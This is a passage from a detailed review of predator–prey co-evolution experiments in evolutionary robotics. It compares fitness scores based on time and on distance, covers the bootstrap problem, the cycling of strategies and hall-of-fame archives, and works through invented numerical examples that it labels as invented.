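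The lapse in wall avoidance is one of the better-supported findings, because it occurred both in simulation and on real robots and the researchers gave the same reason for it each time. The spider strategy has weaker support, because the examples in these accounts come from simulated runs. *Evolution of Embodied Intelligence* introduces the experiment as one with physical robots, but it reports the spider strategy at generation 70, and the physical runs lasted only 25 generations.

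Floreano and colleagues found every strategy of the physical robots in the simulations as well, but some simulated strategies never appeared on the physical robots. They attribute this to the much greater noise in the real environment, which eliminates brittle solutions. For example, a manoeuvre that works only if the robot turns at exactly the right angle may succeed every time in a simulator with clean readings. On a real robot, small errors make it fail in many trials, so its average score drops and selection removes it.

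This is plausible, but the physical run was also much smaller. It included at most 500 genotypes on each side, compared with 10,000 in a simulated run, and the scores completed only one full swing. Some strategies may be missing because they had not evolved yet. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a simulated run of the same small size or a much longer physical one.

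Accounts also differ on whether controllers evolved in simulation worked on real robots. Floreano and colleagues state in a footnote that these controllers behaved differently when transferred. About a decade later, Floreano and Keller say that real robots behaved as they had in simulation in all the experiments they discuss. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents*, say that the researchers transferred the evolved controllers to the robots and also repeated the most interesting runs directly on them. The footnote deserves more weight because it concerns this particular experiment and was written by the people who had just run it. It is also compatible with the broader finding, since the same kind of strategy can evolve in both settings even if a particular network, tuned to the simulator, behaves differently on a real robot.

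Evolution on the physical robots was fast. Floreano and colleagues report that predators evolved a simple chase, locating the prey and driving towards it while avoiding walls, in less than half as many generations as a single robot had taken to evolve simple obstacle avoidance in their earlier work. They attribute the speed to the gradual improvement of the opponents.

### Robots that change during a trial

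Floreano and Nolfi also wanted to know what would happen if a robot's connection strengths could change during a trial. Miller and Cliff had argued that prey should benefit from unpredictable behaviour, and a predator might benefit from adapting to the particular prey in front of it. Floreano and Nolfi compared three types of controller in simulation, with six runs of 100 generations for each. The networks had the same layout, and every connection took up five bits in the genotype. Only the meaning of the bits differed:

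| Controller | Bit 1 | Bits 2 and 3 | Bits 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | sign | strength | strength |
| Noisy | sign | strength | amount of random noise |
| Learning | sign | learning rule | learning rate |

A connection's sign determines whether its signal raises or lowers the wheel's speed. In a noisy controller, the computer added a new random amount to each connection's strength at every step. Strengths ranged from 0 to 1, and the maximum noise in either direction, which evolved separately for each connection, could be 0, 0.337, 0.667 or 1.

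In a learning controller, each connection began with a random strength. A Hebbian rule then adjusted that strength based on the activity of the two units the connection linked. Under the simplest such rule, a connection grows stronger when both units are active together. Evolution selected among four Hebbian rules and four learning rates, so the genotype specified how a connection would learn but not how strong it would become.

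To compare the two sides, Floreano and Nolfi counted the generations in which each side had the higher score. The resulting index ranges from −100, if the prey were ahead in every generation, to 100, if the predators were. With fixed controllers, the index averaged 16.67 over the six runs, but it varied so much between runs that neither side had a clear advantage.

With noisy controllers, the prey had more noise in their connections than the predators in five of the six runs, and about the same amount in the sixth. The prey's paths changed constantly and were hard to track, but they still avoided walls reasonably well. This was possible partly because the encoding let noise change the strength of a connection but never its sign, so a signal from a nearby wall still pushed the wheels in the right direction.

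This looks like the protean behaviour that Miller and Cliff had predicted, but the evidence that it helped the prey is weak. The index was 11.66, not significantly different from the result with fixed controllers, so noise had not shifted the balance in the prey's favour. It is also unclear whether the difference in noise came mainly from the prey. Floreano and colleagues write that the prey increased their noise more than the predators did, while Floreano and Nolfi emphasise that the predators reduced theirs to keep their pursuit accurate. A random genotype already contains a good deal of noise, so the prey could have ended up noisier simply because noise did less harm to a robot with little information to steer by.

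With noise, the scores of the two sides took about 20 generations to meet, compared with ten for fixed controllers, and the later swings were smaller. Floreano and Nolfi's explanation is that only a fairly general strategy can beat an opponent that varies its behaviour within a single trial, which leaves less room for tactics suited to one particular opponent.

Learning gave the predators a clear advantage. Their index rose to 72, meaning they were ahead in about 86 of every 100 generations, and they scored higher than the prey in all six runs apart from brief reversals. A predator with fixed connections tended to track prey well in only one direction, because turning equally well both ways required all the connections from the camera to be set precisely. In a learning predator, evolution only had to get the signs of the connections right. When the prey appeared on one side, the connections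 from that part of the camera became active and grew stronger, and the predator accelerated towards the prey.

One trial from generation 70 shows this. The prey kept driving in the same circle. The predator turned three times while the connections from its camera strengthened, and on the fourth turn they were strong enough to send it straight at the prey.

The prey in these runs also had learning connections, so the predators might have won only because learning made the prey worse. To check this, Floreano and Nolfi matched the learning predators against prey from a run with fixed controllers. The index was 42, compared with −12 when predators with fixed controllers faced the same prey. The learning predators were therefore better hunters, even against prey that did not learn.

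Learning was much less useful to the prey. A prey robot started each life with random connection strengths and had to develop suitable ones as it drove. This worked for avoiding stationary walls, but an approaching predator left the prey very little time to adapt. The camera gave the predator continuous information from across the arena, while the prey's sensors detected the predator only in the last centimetre or so. Floreano and Nolfi warn that their results depended heavily on these unequal senses, which they had fixed in advance, and that such a simple network may have prevented either side from evolving real prediction.

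They proposed letting evolution choose between noise and learning, and Floreano and colleagues later did this by adding a bit to each connection. The predators consistently evolved learning connections and won almost every trial. The prey switched between noise and learning over the generations, but the choice made no difference to the outcome.

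## What the predators were scored on: time against distance

A designer might reward a predator for getting close to its prey, since a predator just behind the prey seems nearer to catching it than one on the far side of the arena. Cliff and Miller scored their pursuers in a similar way. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada scored their predators only on the time to contact, partly because their physical robots could not measure how far apart they were.

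Floreano and colleagues then checked whether the robots were reducing the distance anyway. They ran new simulations in which time to contact still decided which robots reproduced. The researchers also calculated a second score for each robot, which did not affect selection. The prey's second score was its distance from the predator, and the predator's was 1 minus that distance. If the time score had favoured predators that stay close, the best predators would have done well on both scores.

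The two measures gave nearly the same values for the best prey, but not for the best predators. Floreano and Urzelai, who describe the same test, report that all the predators scored very low on distance, although they were very good at catching prey. The predators spent most of their time far from the prey, for example waiting beside a wall, and attacked only when the prey was in the right position and moving in the right direction.

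The simulated robots started each trial in the middle of the arena, 5 cm apart and facing in random directions, so a predator's distance score was nearly perfect at first. It then fell. Floreano and Urzelai attribute the drop to the prey's greater speed, which made a straight chase unlikely to succeed.

### Two invented predators

An invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. Distance runs from 0 (contact) to 1 (the longest distance possible in the arena), and a trial lasts at most 500 steps. Two predators each start 0.6 from their prey.

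The trailing predator closes steadily to a distance of 0.1 over the first 50 steps and stays there until time runs out. Its prey is faster and speeds up whenever the predator gets any nearer, so they never touch. The waiting predator stays put for 250 steps while its prey drives around at an average distance of 0.6. Then the prey comes towards it, and the distance shrinks steadily to zero at step 300, when they touch.

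The time score is 1 − t/500, where t is the step at which they touch:

trailing: 1 − 500/500 = 0

waiting: 1 − 300/500 = 0.4

The distance score is 1 minus the average distance during the trial:

trailing: 1 − (50 × 0.35 + 450 × 0.1)/500 = 0.875

waiting: 1 − (250 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.3)/300 = 0.45

The waiting predator scores better on time, but the trailing predator scores much better on distance. If the designer counted the 200 steps remaining after contact as zero distance, the waiting predator's distance score would rise to 0.67, still well below the trailing predator's 0.875.

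Individuals in the best fifth of each population all had the same number of offspring, so only the order of the scores mattered. If the two predators were competing for the last place in that fifth, the one that catches its prey would be selected under the time score, but would lose to the one that never does under the distance score. A population evolved on distance might end up full of predators that follow prey very well without catching it.

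### Measured on distance, but not selected on it

The finding about the predators is firmer than the finding about the prey. In any single trial, a better score for one side means a worse score for the other, on both time and distance. The two measures therefore cannot agree for the prey and disagree for the predator in the same trial. They could in this test because the researchers compared the best prey and the best predators of each generation, which faced different opponents.

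A very good prey robot survives nearly all its trials, and against predators that mostly wait, it will usually be far from them. It can therefore score high on distance without doing anything to increase the distance. Floreano and colleagues write that prey generally attempt to maximise the distance, but the scores alone don't show this. In the run that Floreano described, the prey of generation 99 escaped, then approached the predator again and circled it.

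Floreano and colleagues concluded from the predators' results that co-evolution can find unexpected and efficient solutions as long as the designer does not force it in a set direction. They speculated that a heavily constrained system would end in trivial solutions or random search. The test supports a narrower claim, that a distance score would have undervalued the strategies that worked. It doesn't show what would have evolved under a distance score, because the researchers never selected robots on distance. Close pursuit might have evolved, or perhaps another unexpected kind of ambush.

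To settle the matter, a researcher would have to evolve one group of predators on time and another on distance, with the same robots, arena and number of runs. Both groups would then hunt the same prey, ideally prey neither had met, and the researcher would compare their times to contact.

Cliff and Miller's simulations cannot replace the missing group, because their world had no walls to wait against and their robots differed in many ways. Their scoring rule also differed from the measure in this test. Floreano and Urzelai describe it as a distance score for both sides, but Cliff and Miller scored only the pursuers for approaching their opponents.

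That difference matters in the invented example. If a widening gap counts as negative approach, the total approach depends only on the starting and final distances. The trailing predator would get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The waiting predator would get the full 0.6 and the contact bonus, so it would win, as it does when scored on time. Both methods reward closeness, but averaging distance over the trial favours the trailing predator because it gives credit for every moment spent near the prey.

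### How much of the answer a score contains

Time to contact and distance are both single numbers that a computer can calculate after a trial, so it isn't obvious why one is more restrictive. Floreano and Urzelai proposed a framework called fitness space for comparing fitness functions along three dimensions.

The functional–behavioural dimension runs from scores that measure how the controller works, such as the rhythm of the signals it sends to a robot's legs, to scores that measure its effects, such as the distance the robot covers. The explicit–implicit dimension is how much constraint the designer imposes, and the number of terms in the formula is a rough guide to this. The external–internal dimension depends on whether the robot itself can measure the quantity. A robot can read its own battery level, but it would need an overhead camera or some other positioning system to measure its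 exact distance from another robot.

| | Time to contact | Distance from the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Functional or behavioural | behavioural | behavioural |
| Explicit or implicit | implicit (one term) | implicit (one term) |
| External or internal | internal (the robot's own clock) | external |

The two differ only in the last row. Floreano and Urzelai argue that external scores appeal to designers because they match what an observer sees and every quantity is freely available in a simulation. But such a score may require behaviour too difficult for the robot's sensors and motors. They give the example of constantly closing in on a prey robot that moves twice as fast.

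They add that an internal score does not always leave evolution more freedom. For instance, a designer could reward a predator for keeping the prey in the middle of its camera image. The robot can measure this itself, but rewarding it still prescribes a way of hunting. The framework puts fitness functions in order, from conventional optimisation (functional, explicit and external) to the self-organisation of autonomous robots (behavioural, implicit and internal), but it does not measure how far apart two functions are.

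Counting terms is also not enough, because a single term can contain a large part of the solution. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) sorts fitness functions into seven classes, ranked by how much prior knowledge of the solution the designer builds into them. The last column gives invented examples of what each class might look like for a predator.

| Class | Prior knowledge | Example for a predator |
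|---|---|---|
| Training data | very high | copy the motor commands of a human driver |
| Behavioural | high | turn towards the side where the camera detects prey |
| Functional incremental | moderate to high | first face the prey, in later generations catch it |
| Tailored | moderate | catch the prey, with some credit for getting close |
| Environmental incremental | moderate | catch the prey, which the designer makes faster in stages |
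| Competitive | very low to moderate | catch prey that are evolving too |
| Aggregate | very low | catch the prey, by any means |

The word "behavioural" means different things in the two schemes. For Floreano and Urzelai, the distance a walking robot covers is a behavioural measure because it is an effect of what the controller does. For Nelson and colleagues, it is an aggregate measure because it records what the robot achieved, not how it moved. They reserve "behavioural" for scores that reward particular actions.

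Nelson and colleagues class the time-to-contact scores as aggregate and discuss them under competitive selection because each robot's score depends on its opponents. They describe such scores as giving weak but unbiased information, which is why the experimenters averaged over several trials. Cliff and Miller's pursuer score is tailored because it gives credit for closeness, while their evader score is aggregate.

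According to the survey, a score for closeness assumes that being nearer to the goal is always better. This may be false among walls and corridors, where the route to the goal can lead away from it at first. *Investigating an A star Algorithm Based Fitness Function* (2018) describes an attempt to correct for this in navigation tasks with an algorithm that finds a short route around obstacles. In most cases the robots became fitter than robots scored on plain distance, but performance varied too much for a firm conclusion. A better measure of the route would not help much in the chase, where the assumption fails because the prey moves. The shortest route to where the prey is now may not be the way to catch it.

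### Getting the first generation to score

Designers have a good reason to put knowledge of the task into the fitness function. Denzinger and Schur point out in *On Customizing Evolutionary Learning of Agent Behavior* that it is one of the few places where designers can give an evolutionary algorithm any such knowledge. Without that knowledge, evolution may run into the bootstrap problem on a difficult task.

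Andrew Nelson, who later led the survey, describes two conflicting needs. The score has to distinguish between controllers that cannot yet do the task at all, but it should also contain as little as possible of the designer's own solution, especially when people don't understand the task well. In his 2003 dissertation, *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics*, Nelson tried to meet both needs with a two-part score.

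His robots played capture the flag. Each team of two robots searched a maze for the other team's goal object, and the first robot to come within range of its target won for its team. The controllers were large for the field, with 150 inputs from a camera and about 5,000 connections. Each population had 40 controllers, and every controller played two scored games per generation, with a copy of it driving each robot on its team.

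A controller that won neither game scored zero or less. It lost points in proportion to how far its best robot fell short of travelling half the length of the maze. It lost more if robots got stuck or if it sent the motors commands beyond their range. A controller that won at least one game had none of these penalties and got 3 points for two wins, 1 for a win and a draw, and 0.5 for a win and a loss.

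The guidance faded out by itself. The better half of the population reproduced, so once half the controllers were winning games, the distance they travelled no longer affected which ones had offspring. (The survey gives a different formula for these experiments, and says that the whole population switched to it as soon as any controller won a game. That would end the guidance much sooner. The dissertation's account is the more detailed one.)

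In a population that evolved in the most difficult maze from the start, no controller won a game in the first 25 generations (about 2,000 games), so selection depended entirely on the guiding part of the score. Wins then slowly became more frequent, and after about generation 300 they were the main factor in selection.

Nelson tested the best evolved controllers against one he had programmed by hand. The strongest came from a population that had evolved in a series of increasingly difficult mazes. In the hardest test maze, that population's best controller from generation 50 won 14 games and lost 139, while its best from generation 450 won 103 and lost 89. The other games were draws. The improvement between those generations is far too large to be luck. The later controller's margin of 14 in 192 decided games could easily be luck, so it was about as good as the programmed one.

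The second part of the score probably accounts for much of the improvement in searching. In Nelson's sample games, robots from generations 250 and 350 travelled through the maze without getting stuck but found no goal, while robots from generation 450 won. Robots that can already cross half the maze gain nothing more from the guidance, so something else must have favoured the better searchers.

Nelson ran each condition only once and did not run a comparison that counted only wins from the beginning. The 2,000 games without a win are still strong evidence that such a run would have started slowly, if at all. The guidance also prescribed very little, since any player has to move through the maze and the score did not reward moving in a particular direction. A reward for getting close to the other team's goal would have been a much stronger hint, but often a misleading one in a maze.

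Nelson's robots also competed against one another, but competition did not solve the bootstrap problem for them as it had for the predators. The predators' arena was small enough that some of them were bound to hit a clumsy prey robot by accident. In capture the flag, the opponent's goal is just as far away when the opponent is clumsy. A score based only on the outcome can get evolution started if beginners sometimes succeed by accident, and whether they do depends on the task as much as on the score.

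### Guidance that success can overrule

In *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers*, Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen combined distance and time in a single score. Their small wheeled robot had to rescue a teammate by leaving a room with obstacles, finding the teammate in a maze and leading it back to the room. They expected evolution to struggle to start on the whole task, so they divided it into parts, evolved networks for the parts, and then evolved further networks to switch between them. The finished controller succeeded in more than 90% of its attempts, both in simulation and on real robots.

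For leaving the room, the score depended on whether the robot succeeded:

robot gets out: 5 + (T − t)/T

robot does not get out: (d₀ − d)/d₀

Here T is the time limit, t the time taken, d₀ the distance from the centre of the room to the exit, and d the robot's closest distance to the exit. Getting closer to the exit can raise a failing robot's score to at most 1, while any robot that gets out scores at least 5.

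A similar rule would rank the two invented predators correctly. The trailing predator would score (0.6 − 0.1)/0.6, or about 0.83, and the waiting predator would score 5 + 200/500 = 5.4. But until a predator could catch something, the rule would still give higher scores to those that got close, and the first generations might learn to chase.

Even with guidance, only three of ten evolutionary runs on the exit task produced controllers that got the robot out of the room more than 90% of the time. In the other seven, the robots mostly circled or spun, often hitting walls and obstacles and sometimes finding the exit by chance.

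Designers can also keep the same score and make the task easier at first. Duarte and colleagues describe a prey-capture study by Gomez and Miikkulainen in which the prey at first stood still and then moved faster in stages. This helped evolution get started, and the resulting controllers were more efficient and more general than those evolved on the full task from the beginning. But Christensen and Dorigo found no benefit from either separate sub-tasks or increasingly difficult surroundings when they evolved connected robots to move towards a light while avoiding holes. Duarte and colleagues describe that task as highly integrated, so practising parts of it may have helped little.

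Direct comparisons of scores are rare, and their results conflict. In one experiment included in the survey by Nelson and colleagues, researchers used four fitness functions to evolve a robot to push a box towards a light. The first rewarded the total distance the box moved, minus half the robot's final distance from the box. The second applied the same idea at every time step. The other two rewarded particular sensor readings, and one of these also rewarded fast, straight driving. All four worked, but the first, which was based on the final result, contained the least prior knowledge and reportedly gave the best controllers. Nelson and colleagues caution that the result is not statistically conclusive. It also doesn't favour leaving distance out, since the best score included it.

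On the other side, *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) compares four of the survey's classes of fitness function in simulation, on tasks such as avoiding obstacles and finding a goal. Building more prior knowledge into the function could make it easier to evolve robots for a task. None of these tasks involved an opponent that adapts, so they are weak evidence on whether a distance score would have prevented the predators' ambushes.

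The survey also describes two attempts at a fairly difficult task, in which a robot with a gripper had to pick up a peg and drop it outside the arena. One group used an elaborate score that in effect allowed only one overall solution. It succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, in simulation and on a real robot. The other group scored only how quickly the robot finished, much as the predators were scored. Its robots started with the peg already in the gripper, then with the peg directly in front of them, and finally at a random position. This also worked, though the group tested it only in simulation. A score that measures only the outcome can therefore be enough for a task with several steps, but the designers used their knowledge of those steps to choose the starting positions.

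The published record probably makes outcome-only scores look more dependable than they are. Nelson and colleagues note that researchers rarely publish attempts that produced no working controller. Populations that never started to improve fall into this group. The same bias hides failures of guided scores, such as robots that collected the intermediate rewards and got no further.

The designer could also keep the guiding score and the outcome separate instead of adding them together. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* presents this as a way to start evolution without the poor local optima that a combined score can create. In the usual form of the method, a controller is ranked lower only if some other controller is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The trailing predator is better on distance and the waiting predator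 is better on time, so selection could keep both, and the designer would not have to decide in advance how much weight to give closeness.

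## Why the same strategies kept returning

Predators that lie in wait catch fast prey, but prey that stay put are safe from them, so the advantage may not last. In their 1998 experiments, Nolfi and Floreano tested whether co-evolution still makes robots better in the long run. They simulated the Khepera predator and prey and scored each contest as a win or a loss. They ran the experiment ten times for 100 generations, each time from new random genotypes. After the first few generations, every robot faced the best opponents of the ten preceding generations.

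### The Master Tournament

Because of the Red Queen effect, Nolfi and Floreano could not tell from the scores of these contests whether the robots were improving. So after each run they held a Master Tournament, which matched the best predator and the best prey of every generation against the best opponent from each of the 100 generations, including those that evolved later. A robot's result is the number of opponents it beats, from 0 to 100. Cliff and Miller's CIAO plots cover only contests with ancestral opponents. The Master Tournament adds later opponents, so it also shows how a robot copes with strategies that its ancestors never met.

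Suppose every robot beat all opponents from earlier generations and lost to all opponents from later ones. The best predator of generation 30 would then score about 30 and the best of generation 90 about 90, and the prey's scores would rise in the same way.

Averaged over the ten runs, neither side's results improved. Individual runs improved for periods, but sudden drops sometimes followed. These drops came at different generations in different runs, so the rises and falls cancelled out in the average. Even in the best run, predators did about as well against prey from later generations as against prey from earlier ones. In *Coevolution*, the slides that accompany their textbook, Floreano and Mattiussi describe a slightly better result for this type of experiment, with some progress in the first 20 generations and none afterwards.

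### Four strategies in a circle

When Nolfi and Floreano watched the best robots of successive generations, they found the same few kinds of behaviour in all ten runs. Predators either chased the prey or stayed in one area and attacked only when the prey was in the right position. Prey either drove fast around the arena or hid by staying still or close to a wall until their sensors detected a predator.

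| Predator | Prey | Usual winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| chases | hides | predator | the prey cannot detect an approach from its blind sides |
| chases | runs | prey | the prey is twice as fast |
| lies in wait | runs | predator | the prey drives into reach |
| lies in wait | hides | prey | neither approaches, and time runs out |

In each row, the losing side can win by switching to its other strategy, which leads to the next row. Prey that hide lose to chasers, so they do better if they run. The predators then do better by lying in wait. After that, the prey do better by hiding again and the predators by chasing again, which brings both sides back to the first row. Each switch is an improvement against the current opponents, but after four switches neither side is better than it was at the start. The cycle also depends on the genotypes. If a few mutations can turn a runner into a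 hider, that change will evolve sooner than a better way of running.

In the best run, the predators began lying in wait at generation 10, switched to chasing at generation 38, and returned to lying in wait at generation 57. The prey began running at generation 21, stopped at generation 36, and started again at generations 58 and 98.

These dates only partly fit the table. The prey stopped running at about generation 36 and the predators stopped lying in wait at about generation 38, which is the expected order. But when the prey first took up running, the predators had already been lying in wait for 11 generations, and running should lose to lying in wait. The prey returned to running at generation 58, one generation after the predators had gone back to lying in wait. This is easier to explain, because nine of the prey's ten opponents still came from before the predators' switch.

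Nolfi and Floreano acknowledge that their diagram simplifies the real process. Each entry in the table stands for a class of similar behaviours, a strategy beats another only with a certain probability, and a population usually contains more than one strategy at a time. When they plotted the robots' average speed against average distance from the opponent, the prey fell into two clear groups, but the predators were spread along a continuum between chasing and waiting.

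*Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) shows that grids of wins and losses cannot rule out the possibility that the strategies came and went by chance. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players. With a simple genotype, the populations cycled regularly and the grid showed diagonal bands. A more complex genotype made the cycles irregular and the grid a patchwork. Random drift in both populations, with selection switched off, also produced a patchwork. Of 22 published grids, including those of Nolfi and Floreano, ten were patchworks and none had regular bands.

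The order of events is better evidence. In a cycle, a change in one population makes a particular change in the other likely, whereas two drifting populations change independently. In Cartlidge and Bullock's irregular cycle, whenever one side turned to rock, the other then turned to paper. Besides having a grid, Nolfi and Floreano had watched the behaviour and could explain who wins each pairing. However, their best run has too few dated changes to establish an order, and they do not report how often each strategy beat each of the others. There is therefore good evidence that the same strategies returned, but weaker evidence for their exact sequence.

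### The prey that could do both

The prey sometimes evolved a mixture of the two strategies, circling in one place until they detected a predator and then driving away fast. This could in principle work against both kinds of predator, though it failed when a predator approached from a blind side. The mixture did not last, and Nolfi and Floreano suggest in *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, a shorter version of the study, that it may have been less effective against either kind of predator than the pure strategy suited to that kind.

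Some invented escape rates show how a robot that is better overall can lose out in this way:

| Prey | Against chasers | Against predators in wait | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| hides | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| runs | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| mixes both | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The mixed strategy has the best average escape rate, but if all ten recent champions lie in wait, hiders escape 90% of the time and displace it. If w is the share of opponents that lie in wait, hiders escape 30 + 60w percent of the time and runners 90 − 60w percent. The mixed strategy does better than both only when w is between ¼ and ¾. When a population faces one kind of opponent for twenty generations and then the other, w will rarely be in that range, so selection keeps replacing the mixed strategy with hiding or running.

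### Testing against all past champions

An obvious remedy is to keep the old opponents. Rosin and Belew had proposed a "hall of fame", which stores the best individual of every generation for use in later tests. Nolfi and Floreano ran ten more simulations in which the only change was that each robot met ten opponents drawn at random from all previous generations.

This time the Master Tournament results rose steadily and ended close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before, but kept and refined them instead of suddenly switching. Even in the best run, though, the prey went through two phases in which they lost to most of the predators from a few generations earlier.

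The Master Tournament overstates how good the hall-of-fame robots are, because it tests them on the same past champions they evolved against. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, compare this to confusing a training set with a test set. Nolfi and Floreano therefore also matched the best robots from the ten hall-of-fame runs against the best from the ten standard runs. The hall-of-fame robots did better, both as predators and as prey, but by less than the tournament curves suggested, and the results varied a lot from run to run.

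A hall of fame also has a drawback, which grows as the archive fills. At generation 20, about five of a robot's ten opponents come from the last ten generations, but at generation 100 only about one does. Selection then depends mostly on robots that no longer evolve, and little on the current opponents, which were supposed to supply ever harder challenges. Miconi and Channon call this "ossification" in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* and argue that it fits the robots to the history of one particular run.

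Researchers still use the idea. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model evolves programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. Each new program faces a growing history of earlier ones, which is meant to favour generalists.

### Better senses and more varied arenas

Nolfi and Floreano suspected that the prey's poor senses were one cause of the cycle. A prey robot that detects a predator only at the last moment, and not from every side, can improve its hiding or its running only to a limited degree. After that, it can do better only by switching strategies. They therefore gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and returned to using opponents from the ten preceding generations.

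Master Tournament results now rose significantly for both predators and prey without a hall of fame, although the prey generally did better. In the best run, however, the predators got worse again in the last 20 generations.

They then combined the camera with the hall of fame. The tournament results rose even more, especially for the prey, but the direct contests between the two groups turned out differently from before:

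| | Prey without a camera | Prey with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Better predators | hall of fame | standard |
| Better prey | hall of fame | depends on the predators |

With the camera, standard predators did better than hall-of-fame predators against both groups of prey. Each group of prey was better than the other at escaping predators from its own condition. The results again varied widely between runs, so this is only a tendency. It fits the explanation that a hall of fame helps when standard co-evolution would otherwise cycle through the same strategies, but hinders evolution when an arms race is already under way. Later accounts sometimes omit this distinction. Simione and Nolfi, for example, cite the 1998 study only for the hall of fame's worse result.

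The tournament curves had favoured the hall of fame in both conditions, so they could not have shown the reversal. Robots evolved with the hall of fame made more historical progress, which is measured against opponents from their own run, but they were no better, or even worse, against robots from outside that run.

Nolfi and Floreano's third idea was to make the surroundings richer. Prey without a camera and their predators had two trials in each of five arenas, which ranged from 35 to 60 cm across. Three arenas contained cylindrical obstacles, and one of those three also had an inner wall with a doorway. They reasoned that walls and obstacles do not evolve, so the ability to avoid them benefits a robot whatever its opponents do. A sudden change of strategy that destroys this ability is therefore less likely to spread.

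Adding obstacles improved results significantly in some of the ten runs, but the average rose only slightly, and only in the first 20 generations. Obstacles also have a drawback, since the more a robot's success depends on fixed surroundings, the less its opponents contribute to its evolution.

### Evolving against one fixed champion

Nolfi and Floreano tested whether co-evolution, even if it keeps returning to the same strategies, can produce robots that ordinary evolution could not. They took the best robots from all the experiments described so far, used each as a fixed opponent, and evolved a single population against it from random genotypes for 100 generations. Ordinary evolution produced predators that caught each champion prey and prey that escaped each champion predator, with perfect or nearly perfect results.

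To find a harder problem, the researchers had to change the robots. They removed the cameras, put a small lamp on top of each robot and let both robots use the Khepera's eight light sensors to roughly sense the other's direction and distance. The arena measured 60 cm on each side and contained 13 cylindrical obstacles. Most of the prey that co-evolved there waited until the predator was about 10 cm away before fleeing, drawing the predator into chasing a faster robot.

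In eight of ten runs that evolved predators from scratch against one of these champion prey, even the best predators caught it less than 15% of the time. In nine of the ten co-evolutionary runs, the best predators caught the best prey at least 25% of the time. The bootstrap problem caused the failures. Occasionally a predator caught the champion once, but its offspring usually did not. If every predator in a population of 100 has a 2% chance of a catch in each trial, about 18 of them will make at least one catch in ten trials by luck alone, and selecting those 18 will not make the next generation any better at catching prey.

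This supports co-evolution as a way to get evolution started, but 25% is still a modest success rate. Co-evolution also used twice as many robots, since it evolved both sides. Nolfi and Floreano compared it only with ordinary evolution under an all-or-nothing score, and did not try other remedies for the bootstrap problem, such as starting with slower prey or giving some credit for getting close.

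In the reverse test, by contrast, prey that evolved from scratch against a fixed champion predator became very good at escaping it, even in this harder setting. A fairly simple prey robot could beat a champion predator, however capable, if it evolved against that predator alone.

### Two ways to read the cycle

Cycling can be seen as a failure, because co-evolution finds good strategies and then replaces them with ones that work better against the current opponents but worse against most others. Miconi and Channon found an example among simulated creatures that competed for possession of a cube. They compared champions from about every tenth generation, and one early champion could beat every opposing champion in the sample, including all the later ones. Its successor displaced it because it did slightly better against the current opponent, but the successor's line soon began to lose. However,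 the displaced champion did much worse against creatures from other runs.

Nolfi and Floreano suggest a different reading. If no strategy beats all the others, evolution cannot find one, and the best a population can do is switch to whatever beats its current opponents. This switching is what happens in a cycle, and they call it "an optimal solution". A similar cycle occurs in the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three types. Orange-throated males overpower blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males mate in secret with the females of orange-throated ones, and blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones. Cartlidge and Bullock cite field data in which the numbers of each type rose and fell in turn over six years.

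The main evidence for this second reading is that new robots could so easily beat each champion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a specialist that beats one champion does not show that no good generalist exists. A robot with a mixed strategy, like the rabbit that dodges at random, might be one. Suppose the usual winner of each pairing in the four-strategy table always wins. Prey that randomly hide in half their trials and run in the other half then escape half the time, whatever the predator does. Prey that always hide escape every predator that lies in wait but never escape a chaser.

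A population that keeps cycling may also win about half its contests in the long run, so cycling doesn't necessarily lower its average score. But it matters to someone who wants to use one robot outside the experiment, because a specialist from the wrong point in the cycle may lose every time.

Nolfi and Floreano also mention the possibility of a robot that carries several specialised strategies and picks one to suit its opponent. They speculate that cycling would favour lineages that can switch strategies easily, so the cycles would get shorter and learning within a lifetime would eventually take over. In the best run, the prey returned to running after 37 generations and then after another 40. That shows no sign of shortening, but two intervals are too few to establish a trend.

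A more decisive test would be to evolve predators against a fixed group of champion hiders and champion runners together, since the 1998 tests used only one fixed opponent at a time. If some predators learned to catch both kinds, and then also caught prey from other runs, co-evolution would have missed a workable strategy. If the predators could already catch some of the prey at the start, which would rule out the bootstrap problem, repeated failure would suggest that no such strategy exists, though the search could still have missed one.

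The hall-of-fame runs without a camera already point towards the first reading. They used the same robots in the same arena and produced somewhat more general strategies, so the standard runs had not found the best ones available. Simione and Nolfi's much longer experiments also support it, although their robots had far better senses than the Khepera prey. In those experiments, standard co-evolution made no lasting progress in 150,000 generations, while another selection method did. But even strong generalists can still fail against particular opponents. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), one champion predator could catch most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey robot moved back and forth in front of it.

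## Selecting robots that also beat unfamiliar opponents

A designer who evolves a predator usually wants one that can catch any prey, but selection depends only on the prey that each predator meets. Adding past champions widens the range of opponents, but all of these opponents still come from a single run. Later researchers therefore looked for ways to select robots that also beat opponents they have never met.

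### Three kinds of progress

*The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) distinguishes three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents only, historical progress is improvement against all the run's opponents so far, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. Each kind requires a new robot to do better than its ancestor against the same opponents.

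A direct contest between two robots would be a poor way to compare them, even in a game where they could play each other. Miconi imagines an individual A that beats everyone except Z, while Z loses to everyone except A. Hardly any designer would prefer Z to A, even though Z beats A.

In the following invented example, the figures are the shares of prey that two predators from the same run catch:

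| Prey used in the test | Predator of generation 400 | Predator of generation 500 |
|---|---|---|
| current prey | 40% | 60% |
| all prey of the run so far | 55% | 65% |
| prey from other runs | 50% | 45% |

The later predator has made local and historical progress, but the last row suggests that it has become worse in general.

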